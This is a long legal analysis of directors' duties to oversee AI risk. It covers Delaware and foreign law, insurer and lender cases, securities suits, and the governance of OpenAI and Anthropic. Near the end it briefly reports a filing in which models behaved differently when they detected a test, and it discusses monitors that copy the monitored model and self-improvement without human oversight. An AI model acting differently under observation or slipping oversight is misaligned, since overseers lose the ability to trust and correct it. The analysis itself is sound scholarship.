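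In Delaware, a suit against the directors would probably fail because the company violated no binding rule. In the UK, the executives and perhaps the outside directors could have breached section 174, but a shareholder would struggle to get evidence and permission to sue. The claim would become realistic if the company went bankrupt and a liquidator took over, or if new owners replaced the board.

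German law fits the facts best. If the defect could have destroyed the company, section 91 required the management board to have a system for detecting it, and the executives would have to prove that they had one. If the company could have survived the explosion financially, its claim would have to rest on the general duty of care. In either case, the supervisory board would have to bring the claim, even though doing so might expose its own failure to ask questions.

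The executives would probably be easiest to pursue in Australia, because ASIC could sue them without a bankruptcy, a violation of law or the board's cooperation. The outcome for the outside directors is harder to predict. The law firm Ashurst reads the Star ruling as requiring more diligence in riskier businesses, and a prudent director at this company would surely ask what happens when the software fails. But Star's outside directors won, even though casinos are also risky. ASIC would need to identify something this company's outside directors knew that should have prompted questions, and a specific step that a reasonable director would have taken.

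Blycha and colleagues report that Australia's financial regulators wrote to the firms they supervise in April and May 2026 about preparing for frontier AI, and in August warned of unintended actions by autonomous systems. These warnings don't bind a software company, but they make it harder for a director to call the danger unforeseeable. Blycha and colleagues also argue that a board that neither identified a risk nor adopted controls has made no business judgment that the law can protect. The failure of Bekier's defense supports this argument, though Bekier was an executive who had been told of the risk.

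No court has tested any of this. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, found almost no judicial guidance on what directors must do about AI, and expects lawsuits by injured people against companies to shape those duties. Each successful suit would make similar losses more foreseeable at other companies, and under a negligence standard that alone could change what a careful director has to ask. Most American frontier developers would be unaffected, because the law of Delaware or another US state governs their directors.

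## Board oversight at companies that use AI

Most companies buy AI systems instead of developing them. For example, an insurer might license software that reviews claims, and a bank might build a lending model on top of another company's model. Both must still obey the laws that governed their claims and loans before they had the software. Whether a fault in the software could support an oversight suit therefore depends mainly on which law the fault causes the company to break and how central that law is to the business.

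### When AI use becomes mission-critical

*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, a post from Harvard's ethics center, lists four situations that could lead to an oversight claim. AI may be the company's whole business, it may be central to the company's operations, it may support a high-risk activity, or its routine use may cause foreseeable harm. The last goes well beyond the case law, because it would cover a shop's chatbot that misquotes prices. Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank, asks instead whether the system bears materially on a risk at the core of the company's business or legal obligations.

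That test fits *Marchand* better, because Strine called food safety mission critical, not the machines that made the ice cream. For an insurer, the mission-critical risk is refusing claims unlawfully, and software matters because it can repeat one mistake in every similar claim.

| Company | What the AI does | Existing law a fault could break | A fault that may break no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurer | Reviews requests for treatment | State laws that reserve medical refusals for clinicians; federal law on employee health plans | Approving inflated bills |
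| Lender | Scores applicants | Bans on discrimination in credit; the duty to give specific reasons for a refusal | Underestimating how many borrowers will default |
| Hospital | Flags patients who need urgent care | Bans on discrimination against patients; medical privacy rules | False alarms that waste nurses' time |
| Carmaker | Steers or brakes | Vehicle safety standards; the duty to recall cars with safety defects | Overcautious driving that annoys customers |

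Some insurance statutes regulate the decision that the software makes. A California statute quoted by the insurance broker NFP allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Reed Smith describes laws in California and Illinois that prohibit insurers from relying solely on an algorithm to refuse care, and similar bills introduced in Washington, Nebraska and North Carolina.

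In March 2025, federal judge Dale Drozd let part of a suit over Cigna's PxDx algorithm proceed. Cigna's health plan required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors controlled the algorithm. Drozd rejected a reading of this requirement that let the algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button," according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The case concerned Cigna's fiduciary duty to plan members, not its directors' duty to the company.

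Other suits against insurers rest on contracts. A court let a contract claim over UnitedHealth's use of AI continue but dismissed claims for negligence and unfair insurance practices (Hilton, *Minnesota judge*, 2025). A Kentucky judge let claims proceed against Humana that largely concern whether its contract allows it to use AI to review insurance claims (Mealey's, *Judge*, 2025). These cases could be expensive, because UnitedHealthcare covers 29 percent of people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, and Humana covers 18 percent (Ziegler, 2026). But breaking a promise to customers does not violate positive law, so a contract claim alone gives shareholders little basis for an oversight suit.

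The main federal statute for lenders is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. As Meson notes, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has said that lenders using AI must give applicants specific reasons for a refusal, not items from a generic checklist. In July 2025, Massachusetts settled with a student loan company whose AI models had allegedly disadvantaged applicants by race and immigration status. Bank regulators have also issued guidance on testing models, but it does not bind banks as a statute does.

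Hospitals are harder to classify. Medical device rules apply mostly to the companies that make diagnostic software, and a hospital whose alarm misses a dying patient may have been negligent without breaking any regulation. Many American hospitals are also nonprofits, with no shareholders to bring a derivative suit.

A carmaker's position is closest to Boeing's. In 2025, a jury found Tesla partly to blame for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system, in one of the cases Petrin cites. Such a verdict does not establish that the company violated a safety statute, but an obvious legal question for directors who learn of similar crashes is whether the company must recall the cars.

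Nearly every large company could also use AI to screen job applicants, and federal law makes an employer responsible for discriminatory screening even if another company made the tool. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court also let applicants sue the software vendor. Hiring is rarely as central to a company as food safety was to Blue Bell, so shareholders suing directors would usually need evidence that the directors knew of the discrimination and ignored it.

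### The suits filed so far

In June 2026, lawyers at the firm Akerman wrote in Law360's *Operational AI Washing* that they knew of no final Delaware decision applying the oversight duty to failures of AI governance. None appears to have followed by early December. The nearest ruling came in 2024, in a suit alleging that a telecommunications company had failed to stop its parent from centralizing customer data to train AI. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit because the shareholder had not shown that asking the board to sue would be futile, according to Law360's *Delaware Vice Chancellor* (2024). McCormick has also ruled against a party that made false claims about an AI product, but that case was about fraud, not oversight, according to Bloomberg's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026).

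Shareholders have begun to file derivative suits over AI, mostly about how companies train it. The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026) describes one accusing Adobe's directors of knowingly letting the company train its tools on copyrighted work. The D&O Diary's *New Microsoft Derivative Lawsuit* (2026) describes a similar accusation against Microsoft's directors in a suit filed on June 30. A third suit accuses Alphabet's board of ignoring red flags about unlawful training on creative works, images and voiceprints, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. If directors knew the training was illegal, these cases fall under the *Massey* rule against profitable lawbreaking. They will reveal little about directors' duties at a bank or hospital that only uses AI tools trained by others.

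Securities suits came first and are far more common. Investors bring them over misleading statements that affected their shares' price. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts 15 AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026, against 16 in all of 2025. Only three of the 15 concern a company's use of AI, and most of the others involve developers, data centers or hardware.

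CRA's *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) defines these cases differently and counts 87 between 2021 and March 2026. In 67 of them, investors complained about statements on AI's effect on sales or performance, and in 37 about exaggerated capabilities. Upstart's investors, for example, alleged that its automated loan underwriting needed people to step in. Only the suit against CVS, which owns a health insurer, accused a company of concealing that it used AI at all.

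### CVS, and how a disclosure suit can lead to an oversight suit

CVS's investors allege that the company secretly used AI to refuse expensive care for elderly patients while attributing its profits to strong underlying performance. On August 27, 2026, Judge Margaret Garnett dismissed part of the suit but let investors pursue claims that CVS told "actionable half-truths" about the effects of its AI use, according to Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions*. In a passage quoted by BFA (2026), the investors' law firm, Garnett wrote that prior authorizations and AI reviews had together saved CVS $1.1 billion. She did not decide whether CVS had refused valid claims or violated health insurance law.

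In a securities suit, investors seek compensation for themselves and must show that the company misled them. In an oversight suit, they seek money for the company and must show that its directors acted in bad faith. Either claim can arise without the other. An insurer that disclosed an illegal claims system might have no securities problem, while its directors faced an oversight suit. An insurer with a lawful system could still mislead investors about its profits.

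A disclosure suit can still help shareholders bring an oversight suit. Its allegations may help a shareholder establish a credible basis for inspecting company records, and discovery may produce evidence that shareholders can no longer obtain under section 220. Any settlement is also a loss that the company could try to recover from its directors. Akerman adds that if board papers show a gap between how a company uses AI and what it tells the public, the directors may be sued themselves.

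Shareholders would still have to prove what the directors knew, and the securities claims that survived in the door plug case did not establish that. A board would probably learn of savings of $1.1 billion, but CVS's directors would not know from the figure alone that any refusal was unlawful.

### When AI does the monitoring

Companies also use AI to look for fraud, money laundering and security breaches, and to sort internal complaints, so the software affects what the board hears. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, March 2026), law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that this leaves the legal standard unchanged but alters the evidence of good faith. Directors must try in good faith to have someone test the model, review it periodically and pass its findings upward, he writes, but they don't need to understand how it works. A board that adopts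 a tool and never asks again whether it works may lose the statutory protection Delaware gives directors who rely on others.

Matera accepts that directors are usually not liable if the software misses a crime. But evidence that the software is failing is a warning. Suppose a bank's software used to flag 400 suspicious transfers a month and now flags 40, while regulators' inquiries have doubled. Directors who know about both changes and don't ask why are no longer relying on the software in good faith.

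This is sensible, although one of Matera's precedents doesn't support it. He says liability in *Stone v. Ritter* depended on ignoring repeated violations, but AmSouth's directors won that case, which involved no red flags. The Regions ruling is a closer precedent, because McCormick treated several warnings as reinforcing one another.

Petrin goes further than Matera and says that AI tools fall outside the reliance statutes altogether, because those statutes cover information from certain professionals and experts. The practical difference may be small, since Delaware's statute also protects reliance on officers' reports and company records. A director could therefore rely on a compliance chief who had checked the software's results. A director who consults a chatbot alone would have a much weaker claim to that protection.

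Opaque AI models are harder to check. Bongiorno and colleagues point out that when nobody can tell why a model behaves as it does, a company also struggles to diagnose an incident afterward. Petrin worries that, as a further result, AI could cause harm without anyone having the knowledge or intent that the law requires. He would eventually shift liability toward the company and judge managers mainly on the systems they put in place. Under Delaware's oversight duty, courts already examine a company's systems, but liability still requires bad faith.

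### Could it be careless not to use AI?

Petrin also suggests that directors might breach the duty of care by failing to use AI. They could be expected to use a tool once it is common and demonstrably produces much better results or real savings, and he thinks this may happen first in compliance and risk management. If most banks' software catches twice as many suspicious transfers as human reviewers do, a bank that still relies on human reviewers will have trouble justifying that choice.

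Petrin's argument would rarely make a director liable for damages in Delaware, because exculpation covers careless choices. Shareholders would need evidence of something worse than carelessness, such as directors who rejected better software because they didn't want to know what it would find. The argument is stronger under a negligence standard like Australia's.

### A bank that ignored its drift reports

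Suppose a bank's board approves a model that scores loan applicants, after hearing from the bank's lawyers and an outside tester. The business judgment rule protects that decision. The board also orders quarterly reports on drift, the tendency of a model to become less reliable as current applicants come to differ from those in its training data. These reports make a first-branch claim very difficult. The minutes record no response to any of the four that follow:

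| Report | What it tells the directors | Likely legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| First | The model is predicting defaults less accurately | None, because this is a business risk |
| Second | The model refuses more Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances | A possible legal problem, but the cause is unclear |
| Third | The compliance chief says the refusals violate fair lending law, the stated reasons are false, and the bank should suspend the model | Probably a red flag |
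| Fourth | The bank is still using the model and has refused another 2,000 people | Strong evidence that the directors are consciously ignoring the violation |

Regulators later make the bank pay $40 million, of which $25 million relates to refusals after the third report. A shareholder would have a plausible second-branch claim for about $25 million. The earlier losses would be much harder to recover, because the directors had not yet heard that anyone was breaking the law.

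Slightly different facts could give the directors a defense. If the third report had also described a plan to retrain the model, they could argue, as Boeing's directors did successfully, that management was working on the problem. According to Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026), the Boeing ruling confirms that shareholders must allege "fairly extreme facts." If the report had given only a population stability index of 0.31, most directors would not have recognized a legal problem. That index measures how far the pool of applicants has shifted, and lenders often treat anything above 0.25 as a large change. An accurate technical report can still leave directors honestly unaware of a legal risk, so a board that wants useful warnings should ask for each one to state which law might be at stake.

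### Lawyers' warnings and court rulings

Much of the commentary on AI and the oversight duty comes from firms that advise boards. MoFo's *Red Flags Everywhere!*, for example, is part of a series that also promotes the firm's event for directors' advisers. The article recommends an inventory of AI systems, clear responsibility for each and regular reports to the board. This advice is reasonable, but no Delaware court has held that a board needs an AI inventory. The article also cites the *TransUnion* decision as a warning to passive boards without mentioning that the court dismissed the suit.

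Meson overstates the danger when he calls the decision to deploy AI "a Caremark event" that exposes directors to personal liability before anyone uses the tool. Directors owe the duty from the start, but without a loss to the company there are no damages to recover. He also describes the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, as "mandatory in effect." He writes that courts refer to it but acknowledges that they have not yet produced a body of decisions citing it by name. Following the framework would help a board show good faith, but the SolarWinds ruling on voluntary cybersecurity standards suggests that ignoring it would not by itself violate positive law.

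## Public benefit corporations and nonprofit control at AI developers

Most companies that buy AI systems are ordinary corporations, but two leading frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. A charity controls OpenAI, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's board. These structures give directors more freedom to put safety ahead of profit, but very few people can compel them to do so.

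### The duty to balance

Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance three interests but doesn't rank them. Courts have rarely had to apply this duty, although nearly two dozen public benefit corporations are listed on a stock exchange or plan to be, according to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*.

Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price for shareholders. In the most important ruling so far, *Drakes Landing*, Judge Nathan Cook held on July 29, 2026, that directors of a benefit corporation don't have to (Wachtell Lipton, 2026). The case concerned MPower Financing, a benefit corporation that finances international students. It ran short of cash in early 2025, and shareholders sued after its board approved a financing deal that gave control to two of its largest lenders.

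In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses the sale of Twitter to explain how a benefit corporation differs from an ordinary one. Twitter's directors might have thought Elon Musk was the wrong owner, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties. Directors of a benefit corporation could have weighed the price against the sale's effect on the public.

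Cook dismissed the MPower suit because section 365 also protects directors. A balancing decision satisfies their fiduciary duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." The shareholders could not overcome that protection, according to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026). Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression* notes that Cook suggested courts might review some sales of control more strictly but did not decide what that review would involve.

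Even directors who fail the test will rarely owe damages. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director's failure to balance the required interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation if the director had no conflict of interest. An ordinary exculpation clause therefore protects the director from damages, and a shareholder who wins may get only a court order.

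Members of the public can't sue under section 365. Directors must balance the interests of the people the company affects, but under the statute those interests don't create a duty to those people.

### How much stock a challenger needs

Under Section 367, shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they own, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the company's outstanding shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is the lesser of 2 percent and shares worth $2 million on the day they sue.

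Anthropic's public offering greatly lowered this requirement. In May 2026, investors valued the company at $965 billion, so 2 percent was worth roughly $19.3 billion. The offering price valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), which made 2 percent worth about $30 billion. Once trading began on November 19 (Anthropic, 2026), shareholders needed only $2 million of stock, or 24,097 shares at $83 each. A thousand people with 25 shares each could have met the threshold together.

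The required stake therefore fell by a factor of about 15,000, to roughly one part in 750,000 of the company. That is far easier to meet than the 3 percent that SpaceX, a Texas corporation, requires for any derivative suit. But shareholders who sue would still have to show that a decision was uninformed, conflicted or indefensible.

### The ordinary oversight duty still applies

Directors of a benefit corporation owe the same oversight duty as other Delaware directors. Section 361 applies the rest of the corporate statute to these companies except where the benefit corporation rules differ, and none of those rules removes the oversight duty. The 2 percent and $2 million ownership thresholds apply only to suits over the directors' duty to balance competing interests, so a shareholder with a single share can bring an oversight suit that meets the usual requirements for derivative suits.

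The two duties apply to different failures. Suppose a developer's safety tests are unfinished, and waiting a month for them would cost $2 billion in revenue. If the directors learn this, discuss who might get hurt and release the model anyway, they have made a balancing decision that section 365 will probably protect. If they never ask whether anyone tests the models, that protection doesn't apply, because they haven't made a balancing decision.

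The directors might still argue that a board that ignores safety has merely failed to balance competing interests, and that the statute does not treat this as bad faith. That argument would fit a complaint that the board gave safety too little weight. It is much less convincing if the board knew it had no way of learning about a legal risk, because that was already a breach of loyalty before Delaware had benefit corporations. No Delaware court has decided how the statute and the oversight duty fit together.

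### Whether a safety mission makes safety mission-critical

Anthropic's directors would struggle to argue that safety is a minor part of the business. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, says the company sells "trust and predictability," mainly to businesses such as banks, insurers and drugmakers. An accident that destroyed that trust could harm Anthropic much as listeria harmed Blue Bell. Under Laster's reasoning in the Walmart case, Anthropic's public claims about its safety work would also count against the directors.

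At least every two years, a public benefit corporation must give shareholders a statement of the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts about the results, and an assessment of its progress. The board chooses the standards, so it can choose ones that are easy to meet. But if the statement omits safety, or describes tests that the board never discussed, a shareholder could use it as evidence in an oversight suit.

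A stated mission shows that a risk is important but doesn't make it illegal to take, so the shareholder's main problem remains. Anthropic's mission is also vague. Willison (2026) quotes the company's 2021 charter documents, in which it promised to develop AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity." Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. Neither wording mentions safety or sets a standard that a particular release could clearly fail.

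A shareholder could argue that section 365 is itself a binding law, so directors who knowingly never consider public safety are breaking it. The directors would reply that this is really a balancing claim, so it must meet the ownership threshold. They would probably be right about the threshold, but it has been only a small obstacle at Anthropic since November. A bigger obstacle is that courts have looked for violations of laws that regulate the company's business, while section 365 regulates how directors govern the company.

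A safety mission helps a shareholder's oversight claim most when a statute already applies. If California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published safety framework, and the developer's charter and prospectus present safety as the reason the company exists, the directors can't plausibly claim that compliance was too minor to need the board's attention.

### OpenAI's charity

OpenAI began as a tax-exempt nonprofit and later created for-profit subsidiaries to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled them all, and investors agreed to limits on their profits, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review.

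In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board." That reason bears on oversight, because directors who can't trust the chief executive's reports can't monitor the company. But nearly 670 of the roughly 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

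On October 28, 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, and Microsoft about 27 percent. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had both reviewed the plan and agreed not to oppose it in return for commitments from OpenAI. The most important ones concern control and safety:

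- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's policies would otherwise allow.
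- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, whose meetings he may observe.
- The Foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including Kolter, were not also directors of the company.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The second commitment is much stricter than the balancing duty. In the earlier example, Anthropic's directors could lawfully weigh the $2 billion against the unfinished tests, but OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the money. If minutes or emails showed that they released the model to protect revenue, a shareholder would have good evidence that they knowingly disregarded their instructions. But directors would rarely write that down, and they could give a reason related to the mission, such as staying ahead of a less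 careful rival.

The committee's power to stop a release is also unusual, since the oversight duty gives nobody a veto. The committee sits inside the Foundation, but *Marchand* requires the company's own board to have a way of hearing about the company's central legal risks. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all the Foundation's directors were also directors of the company, so each board usually knew what the other had learned. As fewer directors serve on both boards, a warning could reach Kolter's committee without reaching the company's board. The company would be safer if its own board also received regular reports.

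But sharing directors with the company makes the Foundation a weaker supervisor. If the company's board ignores a danger, the Foundation can replace that board and have the new directors sue, but largely the same people who ignored the danger would make that decision.

### The attorneys general and Musk

A charity has no shareholders. Its directors owe duties to its purpose, and typically only other directors or the state's attorney general can sue to enforce them. The Foundation is incorporated in Delaware and operates in California, so those states' attorneys general are the main outsiders who can act if it abandons its mission.

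Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI's nonprofit and given it tens of millions of dollars, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed the nonprofit's purpose. In May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its promises. Musk was also a poor representative of the public because he owned a competing AI company.

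An attorney general can act without owning stock, and the commitments of October 2025 are more definite than a mission statement, which makes them easier for both offices to enforce. The offices can also demand information before a dispute reaches court. But elected officials have limited staff, many other duties, and an interest in keeping a large employer or taxpayer in the state. California showed in November 2026 that it was willing to sue OpenAI, though over a cyberattack and not over the charity's purpose.

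### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust because it thought benefit corporation status was not enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this status allows directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. With that status alone, shareholders can elect and sue directors, but nobody has a similar role on behalf of humanity.

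The trust holds a special class of stock that has no economic value but lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and they serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. In 2026 they included Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve.

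The trust's majority was weaker in practice shortly before the offering. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the trust could fill four of the seven board seats but had left one empty since May. The board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

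The founders hold most of the remaining power. For the offering, Anthropic issued a single share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose, so investors who bought stock in November can't outvote the founders on any director. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes that Anthropic warned investors it might be hard to replace directors and managers.

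Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the offering documents that the founders and employees together can overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Before the offering, AI Lab Watch had argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently change or abolish the trust, and complained that its terms were secret.

It is also unclear who would act if the trustees neglected their job. The trust has a purpose but no beneficiaries who could sue. According to Anthropic's lawyers, the trust agreement allows suits by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders are unlikely to sue trustees for letting the company make money unsafely, though they might sue trustees who cost them money.

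The trust could help enforce the oversight duty. If the directors ignored lawbreaking, the trustees could replace a majority of the board, and the new directors could have the company sue the old ones without any argument over demand futility. But the trust could also protect the founders. If a shareholder sued over something that only the founders knew, a judge might find the directors chosen by the trustees impartial, and the shareholder would then have to let those directors decide whether the company should sue.

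Anthropic's warnings to investors could be used as evidence against its board. According to Gadinis, the company disclosed in a filing that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that it does not monitor every deployment, and that it may lose sight of its processes because Claude, its AI model, writes most of its code. Federal law requires a majority of directors to sign this kind of filing, so the directors could hardly claim later that they were unaware of these problems. The warnings are still weak evidence of bad faith, since a board that discloses a gap may also be working to close it. The evidence would be stronger if the minutes showed that the directors never discussed the problems again.

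### Who can enforce what

| Obligation | Who can enforce it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight duty at either company | The company, or a shareholder on its behalf | Proving bad faith, usually about a violation of law |
| Balancing duty | Shareholders with 2 percent or, at a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less | Informed and disinterested decisions are almost always safe |
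| Terms of Anthropic's trust | Anthropic and certain large, long-term shareholders | They have little reason to sue trustees for being lax about safety |
| The OpenAI Foundation's charitable purpose | Its directors and the attorneys general | The directors would often have to sue their colleagues |
| OpenAI's commitments of October 2025 | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | Enforcement depends on the priorities of two public offices |

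### Drift toward profit, and guardians who go too far

The Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift* is named after the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's theory that market pressure makes public companies give up their social commitments over time. The usual remedy is to weaken shareholders. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic did this but remained exposed to "superstakeholders," such as employees with valuable equity and technology companies that supply money and computing power. OpenAI's directors had full legal authority to fire Sam Altman in 2023, but a staff revolt backed by Microsoft's job offers forced them to reinstate him in less than a week.

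Anthropic's later decisions partly support this theory. If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can overrule the trust are the founders and employees, whose wealth depends on the company's value. But employees don't always want more profit, and some joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told ABC News that the structure will face a serious test only when safety becomes very expensive.

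*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* warns of the opposite danger, that the people charged with protecting a company's mission do harm by overreaching. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let an independent board protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the occupied West Bank. Several US state pension funds sold their Unilever investments, and the independent board eventually sued Unilever.

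Guardians who overreach at an AI developer could make AI less safe. If OpenAI's employees had carried out their 2023 threat to move to Microsoft, the charity would have controlled a company with almost no staff, and those employees would have built the same models at Microsoft without a charity overseeing them. The directors may have been right about Altman, but they explained their decision badly and had not secured the support they needed. Guardians who stop a release without good reason could likewise drive customers to a developer that takes fewer precautions.

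Both criticisms can be true of the same board, which can be too weak to resist its employees and too abrupt when it tries. Wrongly delaying a release is usually easier to correct than releasing a dangerous system, which is a reason to give guardians a veto and to require them to obtain good information before using it and explain their decisions.

Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board-level safety committee. The requirement would cover developers that have no charity or trust. It would also give shareholders a binding rule to cite, since *Marchand* does not require a committee. A board that knew of the requirement and ignored it would face a serious risk of liability even if no statute regulated its models.

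The committee's powers would matter more than its existence, as the SolarWinds case showed. A useful law would require developers to give the committee test results before a release, and require the committee to report to the board. It might also give the committee a veto like the one at OpenAI. The law would also need to cover developers that are no longer startups, such as Anthropic. If Delaware alone passed it, a developer that disliked the requirement could reincorporate in another state.

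## Would catastrophic AI risk make directors liable?

If an AI system caused a catastrophe, the directors of the Delaware company that developed it would probably owe damages only if they knew the company was breaking a safety law and let it continue, or if they had made no real attempt to find out whether it was. No court has decided such a case. Until 2026, few AI safety laws applied to developers, but several now exist or are about to take effect.

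### The case for liability

Directors of a frontier developer could hardly say they had no warning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote as Anthropic's chief science officer that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight." Recursive self-improvement means an AI system improving the process that produces its own successors. Kaplan identified both a specific danger and a safeguard, human oversight, so a judge could ask whether the board ever received a report on that safeguard.

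The Stanford Law School post on self-improving systems turns this into an oversight claim. It covers systems that make lasting changes to themselves, get better at doing so with each round, and need little human approval. The post argues that the safety of such a system could be mission-critical even at a company with many products, because one failure can spread to every product that depends on the system. The post acknowledges that no court has accepted this argument.

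Companies sometimes do without permanent logs or human approval because monitoring is expensive and experts are scarce. The post's boldest claim is that this is a deliberate economic choice, which would make bad faith easier to show. But managers, rather than directors, usually make that choice, and the business judgment rule normally protects a decision to spend less on something that no law requires. The post's better example is of directors who approve a design without demanding any controls, after advisers tell them it will make the system impossible to monitor.

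The post is also too lenient on uninformed boards. It compares a board whose lawyer never mentioned California's SB 53 with a board that heard about the law and ignored it, and finds bad faith only in the second. Under *Marchand*, the Blue Bell decision, a court could also infer bad faith in the first case if the board had no way of hearing about safety law.

In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025), who wrote that decision, compares AI with asbestos, opioids and leaded gasoline, which companies sold at a profit without ever fully paying for the damage. He wants directors to know how their company makes money from AI, and to see the important systems at work instead of relying on management's descriptions. His cautionary example is Enron, whose directors apparently never learned that the company was using its own shares to insure itself against a fall in its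 share price. Directors of an AI developer could make a similar mistake if they never asked whether the software monitoring a model was a copy of that model.

Strine also recommends a board committee for the risks of the company's main business, because audit committees are busy with finance and their members usually have financial expertise. He adds that employees need a way to raise concerns and that their pay should not depend on sales alone.

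His toughest proposals are for companies, not directors. He thinks that if AI injures someone, a company's ignorance of how the AI works should be "the exact opposite of a defense." He would at first make companies pay for such harm even when they are not at fault, though the law might later excuse those that can prove their systems are safe. If a subsidiary cannot pay, he thinks courts should hold its owners liable.

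These rules would increase a developer's losses, and therefore the amount that shareholders could seek from its directors on the company's behalf. But they would not help prove bad faith, and a company held liable without fault has not necessarily broken any law. Strine does not argue that directors themselves would owe damages.

### The laws a developer can break

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives shareholders the kind of binding rule they lacked in the SolarWinds case. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, update it every year and send risk assessments to the state, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) explains. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

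The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets a fairly low bar for catastrophe, which the 737 MAX crashes would have met several times over. The Act covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 also makes some of a developer's promises enforceable. According to a bill analysis by the California Legislature, a large developer that doesn't follow its published framework can owe up to $1 million per violation. If a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model, and then skips the tests, shareholders can point to a violation of law. But this gives developers a reason to promise little, because a vague framework is hard to violate.

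The state attorney general enforces these penalties, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). A $1 million fine is small for a company worth hundreds of billions, but an oversight suit can seek everything the company lost because of the violation. That amount depends on which duty the company broke. A company that failed to file a report before its model caused a disaster may have lost only the fine because of that failure, but the loss could be billions if it left out a safeguard that its framework required and that would have prevented the disaster.

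Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028, according to a July 2026 Morrison Foerster note. Those audits could matter a great deal in oversight cases, because directors would find it harder to explain away an auditor's finding of a violation than a manager's remark that work is continuing.

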